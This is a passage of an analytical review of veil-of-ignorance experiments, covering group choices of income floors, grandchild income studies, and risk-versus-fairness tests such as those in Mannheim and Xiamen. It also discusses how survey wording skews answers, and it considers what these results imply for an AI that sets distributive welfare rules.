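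The number of groups that chose a floor exaggerates how much the individual students agreed. Just before the discussion, about a quarter of the students ranked the highest average first. Over a quarter of those had changed their minds by the end, but the rest still preferred it to the floor, which their groups had usually adopted. A unanimous vote means that everyone was willing to accept the floor, even if some liked another principle better. That willingness may be what one wants from a principle for people who disagree.

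### How high a floor?

Groups that chose a floor constraint set very different floors. In North America, the average floor was about $11,000 a year for a household, slightly above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as the poverty level. But in Maryland alone, floors ranged from $3,600 to $23,400, a more than sixfold difference. An AI that had to guarantee a minimum would need the number as well as the principle.

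The height of the floor also affects how much the results count against maximin. If a group asked for a floor that no available distribution could provide, the experimenters used the distribution with the highest lowest income, which is the one maximin selects. In Poland, the average floor was $19,733, while none of the practice distributions printed in the book has a lowest income above $15,000. If the Polish groups saw similar figures, a typical Polish floor would have had the same effect as maximin. In the version with earned income, the booklet treated maximin as a floor at 80% of the average income, to preserve some incentive to work, and capped floor constraints at the same level, so the highest floor allowed was equivalent to maximin.

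So the single vote for maximin understates the support for a very high minimum. But this doesn't mean that groups in North America supported maximin. A group that set a floor of $10,000, the most common figure there, was willing to let the poorest stay at $10,000 if this raised the average.

### Repetitions in other countries

A separate team, Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991), ran the Polish sessions and reported them in *Principles of Distributive Justice* as a repetition of the North American experiment. Frohlich and Oppenheimer include these sessions in their totals. Of the Polish groups that agreed on one of the three most popular principles, nine chose a floor, two chose a range constraint and one chose the highest average. In the same version of the experiment, all 14 such groups in North America chose a floor.

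This comparison is a good test of whether the result depends on one political culture, because Poland was under communist rule, Manitoba had a socialist provincial government, and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. The Polish students were also more favourable to redistribution, scoring 15.3 on average against 13.3 in North America on a scale from 4 to 20. The two groups differed much more in how high they set the floor than in which principle they chose.

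Frohlich and Oppenheimer also checked whether students' backgrounds predicted their preferences. The best statistical model explained only about 3% of the variation in initial support for a floor. Political opinions were somewhat more strongly related to support for the highest average, which was more popular among students who leaned Republican. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think background had little influence because the experiment made people reason impartially, and argue that the floor therefore has some claim to be fair. But all of their participants were university students, so the results are weak evidence of what older or less educated people would choose.

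Douglas Bond and Jong Chul Park ran a related experiment in Korea and the United States, and their groups did not generally support maximin either. In 2004, Kaisa Herne and Maria Suojanen compared choices with and without a veil. Behind the veil, 62% of the choices were for a floor and 14% for maximin. In the other condition, participants knew their circumstances but had equal bargaining power and looked for an agreement that nobody could reasonably reject. They chose maximin 60% of the time. This fits Rawls's argument that a society must be able to justify its arrangements to the people at the bottom. It is easier to risk ending up in a bad position than to tell someone already in it that they must accept less. If that explains the result, Rawls's argument about justification supports maximin better than the veil does.

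### A society for a grandchild

The groups chose between rules. Other researchers show people the incomes in different societies and ask where they would rather live, so people don't have to predict a rule's effects.

*A pilot test of using the veil of ignorance approach* (Johannesson and Gerdtham, 1995), an early study, had participants choose between societies with a richer and a poorer group. On average, participants would give up 1 Swedish krona in the richer group to add 0.35 kronor in the poorer one. If the groups are the same size, this means they valued an extra krona for the poorer group about 2.9 times as much as one for the richer group. Someone who considered only the average would value the two equally, while someone who followed maximin would give up any amount in the richer group for the smallest gain in the poorer one, as long as the poorer group stayed poorer.

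*Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing* (Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala, 2002) introduced the imaginary grandchild that Costa-Font and Cowell later used. Nobody knows what a grandchild will earn decades from now, but people still have a reason to choose carefully.

Each person chooses between several pairs of societies that differ in average income and in how widely incomes are spread. Researchers can then calculate how risk-averse a person is from the largest loss of average income they accept in exchange for a narrower spread. This assumes that the answers measure attitudes to risk, which they may not. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues found that people were fairly averse to inequality on average and also cared strongly about relative income, meaning how the grandchild would compare with others. Someone who cared enough about relative income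 would accept a lower income for the grandchild if everybody else's fell by more.

When people care about relative income, a rich person's pay rise makes others worse off by comparison, and if the rich person benefits little from the money, total welfare can fall. In the 2005 follow-up, Carlsson and colleagues used a model that allows for this and found that welfare may fall when someone with a top income earns more. The theories of Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak would never count one person's gain as an overall loss if nobody else's income changed. An AI that maximised a welfare function estimated from such answers could have a reason to destroy a billionaire's money even if no one else received any of it.

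Carlsson, Gupta and Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance in India*, ran a similar experiment with Indian students. The median relative risk aversion was about 3, close to the range of 2 to 3 in the 2005 study, and did not depend on caste. Caste is inherited and strongly affects people's lives, so this is some evidence that the students were not simply choosing what suited their own group.

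With the standard utility function, relative risk aversion of 2 means that an extra pound is worth four times as much to a person as it would be if they had twice the income. At 3, it is worth eight times as much. In the earlier example, half the people in a society have £20,000 and half have £100,000. A person with relative risk aversion of 3, not knowing which person they would be, would find a guaranteed income of about £27,700 just as good as joining that society. They would therefore prefer a society where everyone has £28,000, although its average income is less than half as high.

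This person comes close to maximin but does not follow it. The earlier choice was between a society where half the people have £40,000 and half have £60,000, and one where half have £39,990 and half have £1 million. This person values the first at about £47,100 and the second at about £56,500, so they choose the second, which maximin rejects.

### Are the two results compatible?

The answers about the grandchild suggest very cautious people, while most of the groups in North America settled for a modest floor. The first practice round shows that the same person could give both answers. The averages in that round imply chances of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of landing in each income class, from high to low. These are the guaranteed incomes that would be as good as each distribution, in thousands of dollars, for people with different degrees of relative risk aversion:

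| Relative risk aversion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 3, as with the highest average |
| 3 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 2, as with a floor of $10,000 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 17.8 | 4, as with maximin |

A student with the median level of caution in the Indian experiment would choose the same distribution as a North American group with the most common floor. A slightly less cautious student would appear to be following Harsanyi's principle as the booklet described it, and a slightly more cautious one Rawls's. So in this round, modest differences in caution are enough to produce all three choices, without any disagreement about justice.

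The two results differ in other cases. Under a floor of $10,000, an income of $9,900 is unacceptable whatever anyone else could gain, and how income is divided above the floor doesn't matter. Expected utility has no such threshold and gives more weight to each dollar the lower a person's income is. The groups chose a principle with a threshold, but the booklet didn't offer one that gradually gives more weight to the poor, so we can't tell from their votes which they would have preferred.

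Rawls might object that participants in the society experiments usually know, or can guess, their odds, and that cautious choices make more sense when nobody can know them. Andersson and Lyttkens (1999), in *Preferences for equity in health behind a veil of ignorance*, tested this with life years instead of income. They told some participants their chances of belonging to each of two groups in a society, but not others. Participants in both conditions preferred balanced distributions to extreme ones, and hiding the odds made no visible difference to their preferences. However, no experiment can make participants forget what they value, as a thick veil would require.

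### The lowest income against the average

When two societies differ in several ways, it is hard to tell which difference decided the choice. Conjoint studies vary the features independently over many choices to estimate how much each one adds to a society's appeal. *If You Can Be Reborn, What Is Your Desirable Income Distribution?* (Ogami, Taniguchi and Shibutani, 2018) used this method in Japan. Participants knew how incomes were distributed in each imaginary society, but not how talented or rich they would be in it.

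Participants preferred societies where the lowest income was higher over societies with a higher average income or a larger income gap. Ogami and colleagues conclude that, contrary to earlier experiments, people can support Rawls's idea even behind a thin veil.

The lowest income matters a great deal in these choices, but that doesn't show that people follow maximin. Suppose half the people in a society have an income of 20 and half have 100. A person whose relative risk aversion is only 1, which is lower than that of most people in the grandchild studies, would value this society as much as one where everyone has 44.7. Adding 10 to each of the lower incomes raises that value to 54.8, while adding 10 to each of the higher incomes raises it only to 46.9, although both changes raise the average by the same amount. The first gain is over four times as large as the second, yet this person would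 still accept a lower minimum income in exchange for a large enough gain elsewhere, which maximin rules out.

Maximin is stricter, because it gives no value to a higher average if the lowest income stays the same. To test that, a researcher would have to check whether people are indifferent between societies with the same minimum but different averages. A conjoint estimate is also an average over all participants, so the Japanese result could come from a minority who follow maximin strictly and a majority who give the poor some extra weight.

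### Shares of wealth

The best-known study of this kind is a survey that the psychologists Michael Norton and Dan Ariely published in 2011. Americans chose between unlabeled charts of how nations divide their wealth, knowing that they would occupy a random place in the nation they picked. Most respondents preferred a more equal distribution, based on Sweden's, to the American one. Norton and Ariely also asked what an ideal distribution would look like.

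Ariely reports in *Which Country Would You Choose* that the ideal distribution among more than 5,000 participants was even more equal than Sweden's. Rich and poor respondents, men and women, and people who voted for different parties in 2004 drew very similar distributions. Ariely concludes that Americans disagree much less about justice than their politics suggests.

The agreement is striking, but the question was easy because the charts showed shares of a nation's wealth without showing the total. A respondent could therefore choose a more equal nation without giving anything up, as in the birthday cake example. Americans who argue about taxes often disagree about how much poorer a country becomes when it redistributes more, which the charts left out. Two people could draw the same ideal distribution and still vote for opposite policies because they disagree about the size of that loss.

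When the total is fixed, maximin and Buchak's weighting favour perfect equality, and so does Harsanyi's argument if an extra pound is worth less to the rich. Yet the respondents' ideal gave the richest fifth more than the poorest fifth. Perhaps they thought that some people deserve more, or that older people will have saved more, or did not quite believe that the total was fixed. Whatever the reason, the veil did not lead them to choose only on the basis of their own prospects.

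### How the answer depends on the question

| What people chose | Main result | Bearing on maximin |
|---|---|---|
| A principle, as a group | 63 of 81 groups that agreed chose a floor | One group chose it |
| Amounts for a richer and a poorer group | 1 krona given up for 0.35 | The trade-off has a limit |
| A society for a grandchild | Median relative risk aversion of 2 to 3 | Close to it in some cases |
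| Features of a society to be reborn in | The lowest income outweighs the average | Ogami and colleagues see support for it |
| Shares of a nation's wealth | More equal than Sweden | Can't be separated from other rules |

In every format, most people accept a lower average to improve the position of those at the bottom. A guaranteed minimum attracts the widest support when it is one of the options. It won in countries with very different politics, with and without earned income, and when the booklet did not mention justice. This pattern is compatible with Harsanyi's theory, which concerns utility, but not with simply seeking the highest average income. Only 10 of the 81 groups that agreed on a principle chose to maximize average income, although a sizeable minority of individuals preferred it.

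Studies conflict on how much support maximin gets, and their results vary with the type of question. Maximin gets little support when people see it written as a principle next to an alternative that protects the poorest without ignoring everyone else. It seems to get much more when researchers infer the principle from choices between societies. In those choices, people usually have several reasons to favor raising the lowest income, and a cautious person will often pick the same society as someone who follows maximin.

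The evidence against maximin as a complete rule is stronger, because the group experiments made people consider the options it rules out. But their rejection of maximin depended on what they expected life at the income floor to be like. A student who accepts a floor of $10,000 assumes that a household can manage on it. Rawls thought the parties would refuse to gamble when the worst outcome was intolerable, and almost none of these questions included such an outcome.

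## Do the choices show concern for fairness or dislike of risk?

Someone who votes for a guaranteed minimum out of concern for the poor casts the same vote as someone who wants insurance against being poor. If people are voting for insurance, their votes show how they want their own risks handled, which may not be a good guide to how an AI should treat people who are already badly off.

The simplest way to separate concern for fairness from dislike of risk is to remove other people from the choice. Suppose you first choose between society A, with incomes of 20 and 100, and society B, with incomes of 40 and 60. You then choose between two coin tosses with the same payoffs, which affect only you. Your own prospects are the same in both cases, so if you choose society B but take the riskier coin toss, you must be responding to the presence of other people.

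If you choose the safe option both times, it is harder to tell whether you are cautious and care only about yourself, or are cautious and also care about others. With only two options, a cautious person already picks the more equal one, so concern for others can't change the choice. Experimenters therefore offer a range of distributions, so that the presence of other people can shift a choice slightly.

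### The same gamble with and without another person

Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, ran this comparison with 167 students in Mannheim. The earlier version, Hörisch (2008), has the full design and figures. Participant A has 12 points, worth a euro each, and can pass some of them to participant B, who has none. B receives half of what A passes. If A passes 8 points, both end up with 4, so full equality reduces the total by a third.

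Some students made this decision knowing that they were A. Others decided behind a veil, choosing how much A would pass before the computer made them A or B with equal probability and gave another student the other role. All the students also faced a private gamble with the same payoffs. A random draw decided whether they got A's amount or B's, and nobody received the other amount.

| Average points passed | Knows they are A | Private gamble | Behind the veil |
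|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.61 | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Men | 0.76 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
| Women | 2.37 | 3.69 | 5.00 |

Students passed more than twice as much behind the veil as they did when they knew they were A. But they passed almost as much in the private gamble, where no second person could benefit. On average, the presence of another person added only 0.4 points.

That small average combines different reactions. Of the 131 students who faced both the veil and the gamble, 44% passed the same amount in each, 35% passed more behind the veil, and 21% passed less. Those who passed less seem to have cared about the total payoff. Insuring yourself in a private gamble reduces only your own average payoff, but behind the veil it also reduces the combined payoff for both people.

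Hörisch concludes that the women were motivated by both insurance and equality for its own sake, while for most men the veil only introduced risk. The women passed 1.3 points more behind the veil than in the gamble, a difference that is unlikely to be chance, and the men passed about the same amount in both. However, only 40 women made the veil choice, and a direct test for a difference between the sexes' reactions falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). It is safer to conclude that some people value equality for its own sake than that only women do.

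The experiment also tested an old utilitarian argument that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin behind the veil. Here, maximin means passing 8 points, so that both people get 4. Fourteen students passed 8 behind the veil after choosing less than full insurance in the gamble, and only three passed 8 in both. So most of the students who chose maximin weren't extremely cautious, but wanted equality with someone else. The utilitarian argument is also too strong for this experiment. Because students could pass only whole points, a person who maximises expected utility would pass 8 if their relative risk aversion were about 4 or higher.

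But even behind the veil, only 14% of students chose full equality, and twice as many passed nothing.

### A society with no risk in it

The students in Mannheim played for a few euros, and people are much more cautious about a grandchild's income. If we treat the payoffs as a person's whole income, passing 3 points in the gamble corresponds to a relative risk aversion of about 0.4. Carlsson and colleagues found a median between 2 and 3 for a grandchild's income, and someone with a value of 2 would pass 7 points in the gamble. A gamble can therefore serve as a control for a question about societies only if the stakes are the same.

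Carlsson and colleagues also used imagined societies and lotteries, and measured each person's risk aversion and inequality aversion separately. To measure inequality aversion, they removed the risk, so a narrower spread of incomes no longer worked as insurance. Most people were still willing to pay something to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality.

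This shows that people dislike inequality for reasons other than risk, but these reasons need not be about fairness. You might pay to live in a more equal society because you expect less crime there, as some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did. You might also dislike having less than your neighbours, which could have affected the Mannheim results too. A student who would hate to leave with 2 euros while a stranger leaves with 8 has a reason to pass more behind the veil than in a private gamble, even without caring about the stranger's welfare.

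### An average that hides three groups

Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, asked each person to make many more choices. Their 92 participants, students at Xiamen University in China, each made 40 choices behind the veil and 40 matching choices about private gambles. For each choice, they used a slider to divide money between a high and a low amount, and then had an even chance of receiving either. Behind the veil, another participant received the other amount.

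The cost of equality varied between rounds. Suppose there are 140 units of money and each unit added to the low amount takes three from the high one. The participant can then choose any division from 140 and 0 to 35 and 35. In other rounds, adding a unit to the low amount cost between one and five units, and the budget ranged from 50 to 260. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the 80 choices at random and made payments according to it.

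Heufer and colleagues compared each participant's choices in the two tasks. They found that 24 participants consistently gave more to the poorer person behind the veil than to the bad outcome in the gamble, 17 consistently gave less, and 51 showed no clear difference. If nobody had distinguished between the tasks, chance would have produced about five clear differences instead of 41. These differences don't show up in the averages, which were 30.26 for the poorer person and 30.38 for the bad outcome. Judging by the averages alone, the other person made no difference. Frignani and Ponti had drawn much the same conclusion in 2012 from an experiment that put different people in the two conditions, so they couldn't compare each person's choices across both.

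Some individual patterns were extreme. One participant put most of the money on the good outcome when gambling alone, but divided it almost equally when another person was involved. Another insured heavily against the bad outcome in the gambles, then chose very unequal divisions behind the veil.

Heufer and colleagues call people who choose alike in both tasks egoists, but the label doesn't fit all 51 of them, because some chose too erratically for the test to detect a preference. A second method, which compares the shape of each person's preferences in the two tasks, classified 33% as favouring equality, 28% as favouring the total, and only 17% as egoists, and could not classify the other 22%.

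This is a problem for anyone fitting one welfare function to a whole population's answers. In Xiamen, a function fitted to the average veil choice would nearly match one fitted to private gambles, although at least two-fifths of participants wanted to treat a division between people differently from their own risks. The averages in Mannheim and Xiamen may also differ only because the two samples contained different mixtures of people.

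In Xiamen, the three groups behaved much alike in the private gambles, so people who favoured equality did not appear to be more cautious than the others. The version published in 2025 reports that social preferences were independent of risk preferences. The smallest group had only 17 members, so the test could have missed a modest relationship. In Mannheim, the students who passed less behind the veil than in the gamble were considerably more risk-averse than those who passed more. Part of this difference arises because a student who had already passed 8 points in the gamble could not sensibly pass more behind the veil. The Xiamen result is less exposed to this problem because each person made 40 pairs of choices at varying prices.

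Participants in both experiments were told that the odds were even. A thick veil hides the odds, and people may react differently to unknown odds than to a coin toss. Davidson (2024), in *Cultural theory and political philosophy*, suggests as a hypothesis to be tested that pessimism and dislike of unknown odds influence people's views about justice. A gamble with stated odds can't control for these attitudes. Most participants in Xiamen were, if anything, optimistic, and chose as if the better outcome were more likely. Their choices may not predict what they would do if they had to guess the odds.

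### Choosers with nothing to gain

Experimenters can also remove the insurance motive by asking impartial spectators, who are not affected by the result, to choose. If people behind a veil make the same choices as these spectators, it matters less that self-interest also influences them.

In *Whose impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) tested this with students in Germany. The three people in a group started with unequal endowments they had not earned, and someone then had to divide another 180 units among the three positions. In the most unequal round, the endowments were 0, 20 and 100 units, so giving those positions 100, 80 and 0 would leave everyone with 100.

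The people behind the veil belonged to the group but did not know their position. A "detached observer" had no position in the group and received a fixed payment. An "involved spectator" also received a fixed payment for the decision. Like the group's members, this spectator had a low, medium or high endowment, and knew which one.

In the 2010 version of their paper, Aguiar and colleagues found that detached observers equalised everyone's final amount in 68% of their decisions, compared with 57% for people behind the veil and 54% for involved spectators. The distributions chosen behind the veil were on average 45% more unequal than the observers', measured by the standard deviation of the final amounts.

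The total in this experiment was always 300 units, so every division gave a veiled chooser the same average payoff. Even a slightly cautious chooser had a reason to divide the units equally, as insurance, while someone who enjoyed a gamble could give everything to the best-endowed position and hope to hold it. Self-interest can therefore push a veiled choice towards equality or away from it, depending on the chooser's attitude to risk.

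Aguiar and colleagues also asked participants how willing they were to take risks. Behind the veil, people more willing to take risks chose more unequal distributions. Among observers and spectators, the relationship was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that risk attitudes matter only to people with something at stake, but the data don't rule out that they influence disinterested people too. The estimates for these two roles point in the same direction as the estimate behind the veil and are more than half as large, and each role had 42 people, compared with 156 behind the veil.

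*Rawlsian maximin rule operates as a common cognitive anchor in distributive justice and risky decisions* (Kameda et al., 2016) suggests that concern for fairness and dislike of risk are related. Participants divided rewards among other people, with no share for themselves, and separately chose gambles for themselves. Those who favoured the distribution with the highest minimum tended to avoid risky gambles, and those who favoured the largest total tended to accept them. The researchers also tracked attention and found that participants generally looked most at the worst outcome in both tasks, whichever option they chose.

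Someone can study the worst outcome carefully and decide that it is worth risking, so looking at it doesn't mean they follow maximin. Still, the result suggests that, for some people, caution and concern for the worst-off come from the same habit of thought. Such a person would make the same choice in a gamble and behind the veil, so Heufer and colleagues would call them an egoist, even if they would also protect the worst-off among strangers. A matching gamble shows whether the presence of others changes a choice, which is a narrower question than whether the person cares about them.

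The involved spectators were not impartial either, although they had no stake in the outcome. When they departed from equality, they gave more to the position that matched their own. Those with a low endowment gave the lowest position about 20 units more than detached observers did.

Other studies also find that veiled choosers and outsiders differ, but not always in the same direction. In *To be or not to be involved*, Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009) used questionnaires to compare the standpoint of an outside judge, such as a public official, with that of someone who has an equal chance of holding any position in society. They found systematic differences between the two standpoints, which Harsanyi had treated as interchangeable, in people from different cultures. According to Aguiar and colleagues, the outside judges were more willing to accept policies that move income from the poor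 to the rich. Perhaps this is because respondents were judging economic policies in an imagined society, whereas the German students were correcting an arbitrary inequality at no cost.

*Spectators versus stakeholders with or without veil of ignorance* describes a randomised experiment in which people chose the criterion for distributing money. Spectators tended to guarantee everyone an equal minimum and then reward talent. People behind the veil showed the same tendency, but less strongly. Veil choices were close to spectators' choices in this experiment, but the two diverged in the study by Amiel and colleagues, so a researcher who wants to know what disinterested people would choose should ask them directly and can use veil choices as a comparison.

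### Who bears the loss

Whether people choose from prudence or from concern for others also matters morally. If you accept a coin toss that pays 20 or 100 and get 20, you took that risk for your own chance of 100. In society A, the gain and the loss belong to different people, so somebody else's 100 does not compensate the person with 20.

Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice*. A prudent person accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society as if it were one person. Rawls wrote that utilitarianism therefore "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The objection also applies to Buchak's theory, which allows for more caution than Harsanyi's but still derives priority for the worse-off from an attitude to risk.

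Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve developed the point with an example in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009). A young adult will soon develop either a slight impairment or a very severe one, with equal probability. You can give them one of two treatments, but only before anyone knows which impairment it will be. One would cure the slight impairment, and the other would make the severe one somewhat less bad. If the person, considering only their own interests, would reasonably be indifferent between the two treatments, then you can be indifferent on their behalf.

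Now suppose you know that half of a group will develop the slight impairment and the other half the very severe one, and you can treat only one half. The benefits are the same size as before, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that you should now help those who will be severely impaired, because they are worse off than the others and nothing that happens to the others makes up for it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also use the two cases to argue against prioritarianism. If a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone at a lower level of well-being, treating the severe impairment should have extra weight even when only one person is at risk.

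If they are right, a veil question can mislead even a respondent who follows the instructions perfectly. The respondent has to treat a conflict between people as a risk to one person, which removes the conflict that was supposed to change the answer. The students who chose the same distribution in the gamble and behind the veil may have simply followed the instructions.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the average counts every separate person equally. If we move from society A to society B, the people who had 100 fall to 60, and nobody compensates them either. The separateness of persons shows that any choice leaves someone with an uncompensated loss, but it doesn't show whose loss should count for more. Harsanyi argued in *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions* (1975) that utilities already express how important each benefit is to the person who receives it. On his view, utilities already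 include the greater urgency of a poor person's needs, so giving extra weight to the worse off would count that urgency twice.

His defenders can also change the medical example. Suppose a thousand young adults each independently face an even chance of the slight or the severe impairment, and the treatment for the slight one is worth a little more to each of them. All thousand would choose it for themselves. About five hundred would then become severely impaired without treatment for it, which is almost the same result as in the case where everyone knew from the start which impairment they would have. Insisting on the other treatment would give every one of them a worse prospect than they could have had. But anyone who gives them the treatment they want needs to explain why knowing in advance who would have which impairment would have changed the right decision.

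Otsuka and Voorhoeve's side can answer that the names do matter. Once you know who will be severely impaired, the cure for the slight impairment is worth nothing to those people, and you can't tell them that they had a fair chance to benefit from it. This answer is convincing when people's positions are already fixed, as with caste or a disability from birth, because the only lottery is an imaginary one over who they might have been. Harsanyi's side has the better case when people actually face the risk beforehand, as when they buy health insurance. The question about a grandchild's income mixes the two situations, because being born to particular parents fixes part of that income and the grandchild then faces real risks over a working life.

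## How much do wording, format and the chooser's own position matter?

People's answers about what is fair can depend on whether a survey states wealth in dollars or in percentages, even though their view of fairness shouldn't. Paulo and Pölzler (2020) argue in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* that experiments can test whether the veil of ignorance is effective (it makes judgements more impartial) and robust (irrelevant details don't affect those judgements).

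### Percentages or dollars

Norton and Ariely asked respondents what percentage of the nation's wealth each fifth of households should own, and the ideal nation they described was more equal than Sweden. Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, suspected that this question was too hard. People may know roughly what rich and poor households have, but nobody sees the combined wealth of a fifth of the country.

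So they also asked each respondent how much wealth, in dollars, the average household in each fifth should have. The two questions are logically equivalent, because every fifth contains the same number of households. If the richest fifth owns four times as much as the poorest in total, its average household also owns four times as much. Eriksson and Simpson asked other people to estimate how unequal wealth, teachers' salaries and visits to web pages really are. The table compares the lowest fifth with the highest:

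| Question | People asked | Ratio from percentages | Ratio from averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal household wealth | 249 | 1:4 | 1:50 |
| Actual household wealth | 570 | 1:21 | 1:1,500 |
| Teachers' salaries | 100 | 1:5 | 1:2.4 |
| Visits to web pages | 100 | 1:9 | 1:1,100 |

The change of format affects the poor most. If households in the richest fifth have $1 million each, a ratio of 1:4 gives those in the poorest fifth $250,000, while a ratio of 1:50 gives them $20,000. Individual answers show the same pattern, as 82% of respondents described a more equal ideal in percentages than in dollars.

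Eriksson and Simpson think that people who answer in percentages start from 20% for each fifth and adjust too little. That would explain why percentages gave fairly similar ratios for wealth and web pages, although the real inequalities are enormous (for American wealth, the true ratio is on the order of 1:1,000). It doesn't explain the answers about teachers, where percentages implied more inequality than averages did. Perhaps people start from moderate inequality instead of perfect equality.

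In a follow-up, *The available evidence suggests the percent measure should not be used to study inequality* (2013), Eriksson and Simpson tested whether 100 people could convert average wealth into shares of total wealth. They gave the average for each fifth of a country's population: $1,000, $10,000, $50,000, $200,000 and $1 million. Dividing each figure by the sum of all five shows that the richest fifth has about 79% of the wealth and the poorest has less than 0.1%. Only nine people worked this out. Another 37 thought it was impossible, 48 thought it was possible but didn't know how, and six got it wrong, typically by answering 20% for every fifth.

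Norton and Ariely (2013), in *American's desire for less wealth inequality does not depend on how you ask them*, replied that people want much less inequality than they think exists, whichever question they answer. This is correct, and it is the part of their original result that holds. But an AI that redistributed wealth would need to know how much to redistribute, and the answers from the two formats differ on this by a factor of twelve. Norton and Ariely also suggested that dividing up a fixed total makes people think more about equality. Eriksson and Simpson answered that this can't explain why people who answer in percentages underestimate the inequality between web pages.

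Neither question about the ideal nation required a veil. The arithmetic problem doesn't directly affect Norton and Ariely's other task, in which people picked a nation from charts. But a chart of shares doesn't show what a poor household would own, so respondents who want to know what life there would be like have to do the same conversion. The questions about a grandchild avoid this problem because they state incomes in money.

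In a last experiment, Eriksson and Simpson asked 300 Americans both questions and then explained that typical answers to them conflict. 58% said they had not realised that the percentages and averages were connected, and 5% said they hadn't understood the questions at all. Another 18% said their own answers had been consistent, although they were about as inconsistent as everybody else's. Even after the explanation, people were divided when they had to say which ratio was closer to their ideal, with 57% choosing 1:50 and 43% choosing 1:4.

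### Telling people that they could be anyone

Respondents can understand every number and still answer from their own point of view. Paulo and Pölzler point out that researchers usually ask which principle participants themselves would prefer, not which one Rawls's parties would choose.

*Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* (Inoue, Zenkyo and Sakamoto, 2021) reports survey experiments on how to make the veil work with ordinary respondents. *Experimental Studies on the Significance of Different Person-Viewpoints in Political Philosophy* (Inoue, 2023) describes the wider project, which recruited Japanese adults through a survey company and examined how changing people's viewpoint alters their judgements. Unless the question specifies a viewpoint, respondents told to ignore their own position have to pick one. They might ask what they would want for themselves, what they and others could justify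 to one another, or what an outsider would choose. Inoue links mutual justification with Rawls and the outsider's view with utilitarianism.

Even a brief reminder that roles are undecided can change what people do. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) had pairs of participants play a game in which one player starts with more money than the other and can either leave things as they are or gain at the other's expense. For some decisions, participants learned only that they were the player with the choice. For others, they learned that they had an equal chance of being either player, and said what they would do if the choice were theirs. The computer assigned the roles at random in both cases, so only the information in the instructions differed. Participants chose the selfish option significantly less often when the instructions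 mentioned the other role.

Caution can't explain this. In the Mannheim experiment, a student's choice determined what they would get in either role, so being generous also protected them if they ended up in the weaker one. Here, a participant who ends up in the weaker role depends on the other player's decision, so their own selfishness can never hurt them.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe think that mentioning the other role leads people to ask what would happen if everyone chose as they do, a concern they call Kantian. In their model, a person takes the selfish option when

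G > κL + β(G + L)

where G is the gain to the person choosing, L is the loss to the other player, κ is the strength of the Kantian concern, and β is the person's dislike of being further ahead. Suppose the gain is 10, the loss is 20 and β is 0.1. With κ at 0.2, the right-hand side is 7 and the person takes the money. With κ at 0.4, it is 11 and they leave it. If a sentence in the instructions makes people pay more attention to the Kantian concern, it can change their choice without changing any payoff.

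The same experiment also varied how the choice was described. In half the decisions, the options had neutral labels. In the other half, participants were sellers deciding whether to sell a defective good to a buyer. They were more selfish as sellers, although the payoffs were identical. In the estimates, this comes from a weaker dislike of being ahead, since κ was about the same with both descriptions. A developer who asked people how an AI should treat "customers" and "revenue" might therefore get less generous answers than one who asked about people and money.

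Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe report that some other experiments in which people chose before their roles were decided found no effect of the veil, and that in those that did find one, people behind the veil tended to be more generous. A project led by Pölzler at the University of Graz, scheduled to run from October 2023 to September 2026, set out to measure how much irrelevant factors influence veil judgements and whether the veil does what philosophers want it to do.

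### The prince and the pauper

Rawls wanted a thick veil partly because people who know the odds can favour the position they will probably hold. Leong (2014) tested this in *The Prince and the Pauper* with an unpaid questionnaire about identical twins separated at birth. Twin A grew up in a rich neighbourhood, went to a good school and has a well-paid job. Twin B grew up poor, dropped out of school and struggles to make ends meet. Leong asked respondents whether it would be fair for the twins to exchange positions if they got the chance.

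Of the 195 respondents, 60% said yes when they did not know which twin they would be. Only 16% said yes when they were certain to be the rich twin, and 72% did when they were certain to be the poor one. So at least 56% changed their answer depending on which twin they imagined being. Self-interest had a very large effect, even though no real money was at stake.

Respondents then learned that A had $1 million and B had nothing, and chose one of four ways to divide the money. Leong told them the probability that they would be A:

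| A's share and B's share | 20% chance of being A | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 each | 65% | 34% | 24% |
| $1 million and nothing | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| $800,000 and $200,000 | 24% | 22% | 55% |
| $200,000 and $800,000 | 8% | 40% | 15% |

Leong concludes that people behind a thin veil favour the unjust status quo, particularly when they expect to be rich, and that only a thick veil makes them impartial. The answers become more favourable to A as the chance of being A rises to 80%, but self-interest explains the results in the table less well than it seems to.

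Suppose someone has a 20% chance of being A and gives A $200,000 and B $800,000. They then have an 80% chance of getting $800,000 and a 20% chance of getting $200,000. Someone with an 80% chance of being A who gives A $800,000 and B $200,000 faces the same gamble. Only 8% of respondents took it in the first case, but 55% did in the second. Neither selfishness nor caution can explain this difference, since the person's prospects are identical.

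Respondents may have thought A had some claim to money A already owned, but that doesn't fit the answers at even odds, where the most popular choice was to give B $800,000. All four divisions offer the same average at those odds, so a cautious person who cared only about their own prospects would have split the money equally. Some respondents probably wanted to compensate B for a hard life, and some may have been confused by the odds.

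The study also can't show how a thick veil would affect the division of the money, because when respondents didn't know the odds, Leong asked them only about exchanging places. When Andersson and Lyttkens hid the odds and kept the choices the same, they found no visible difference. Leong's results do support the narrower point that the odds have to be equal, as they are in Harsanyi's theory, because an 80% chance of being the rich twin leaves most of the chooser's self-interest in place.

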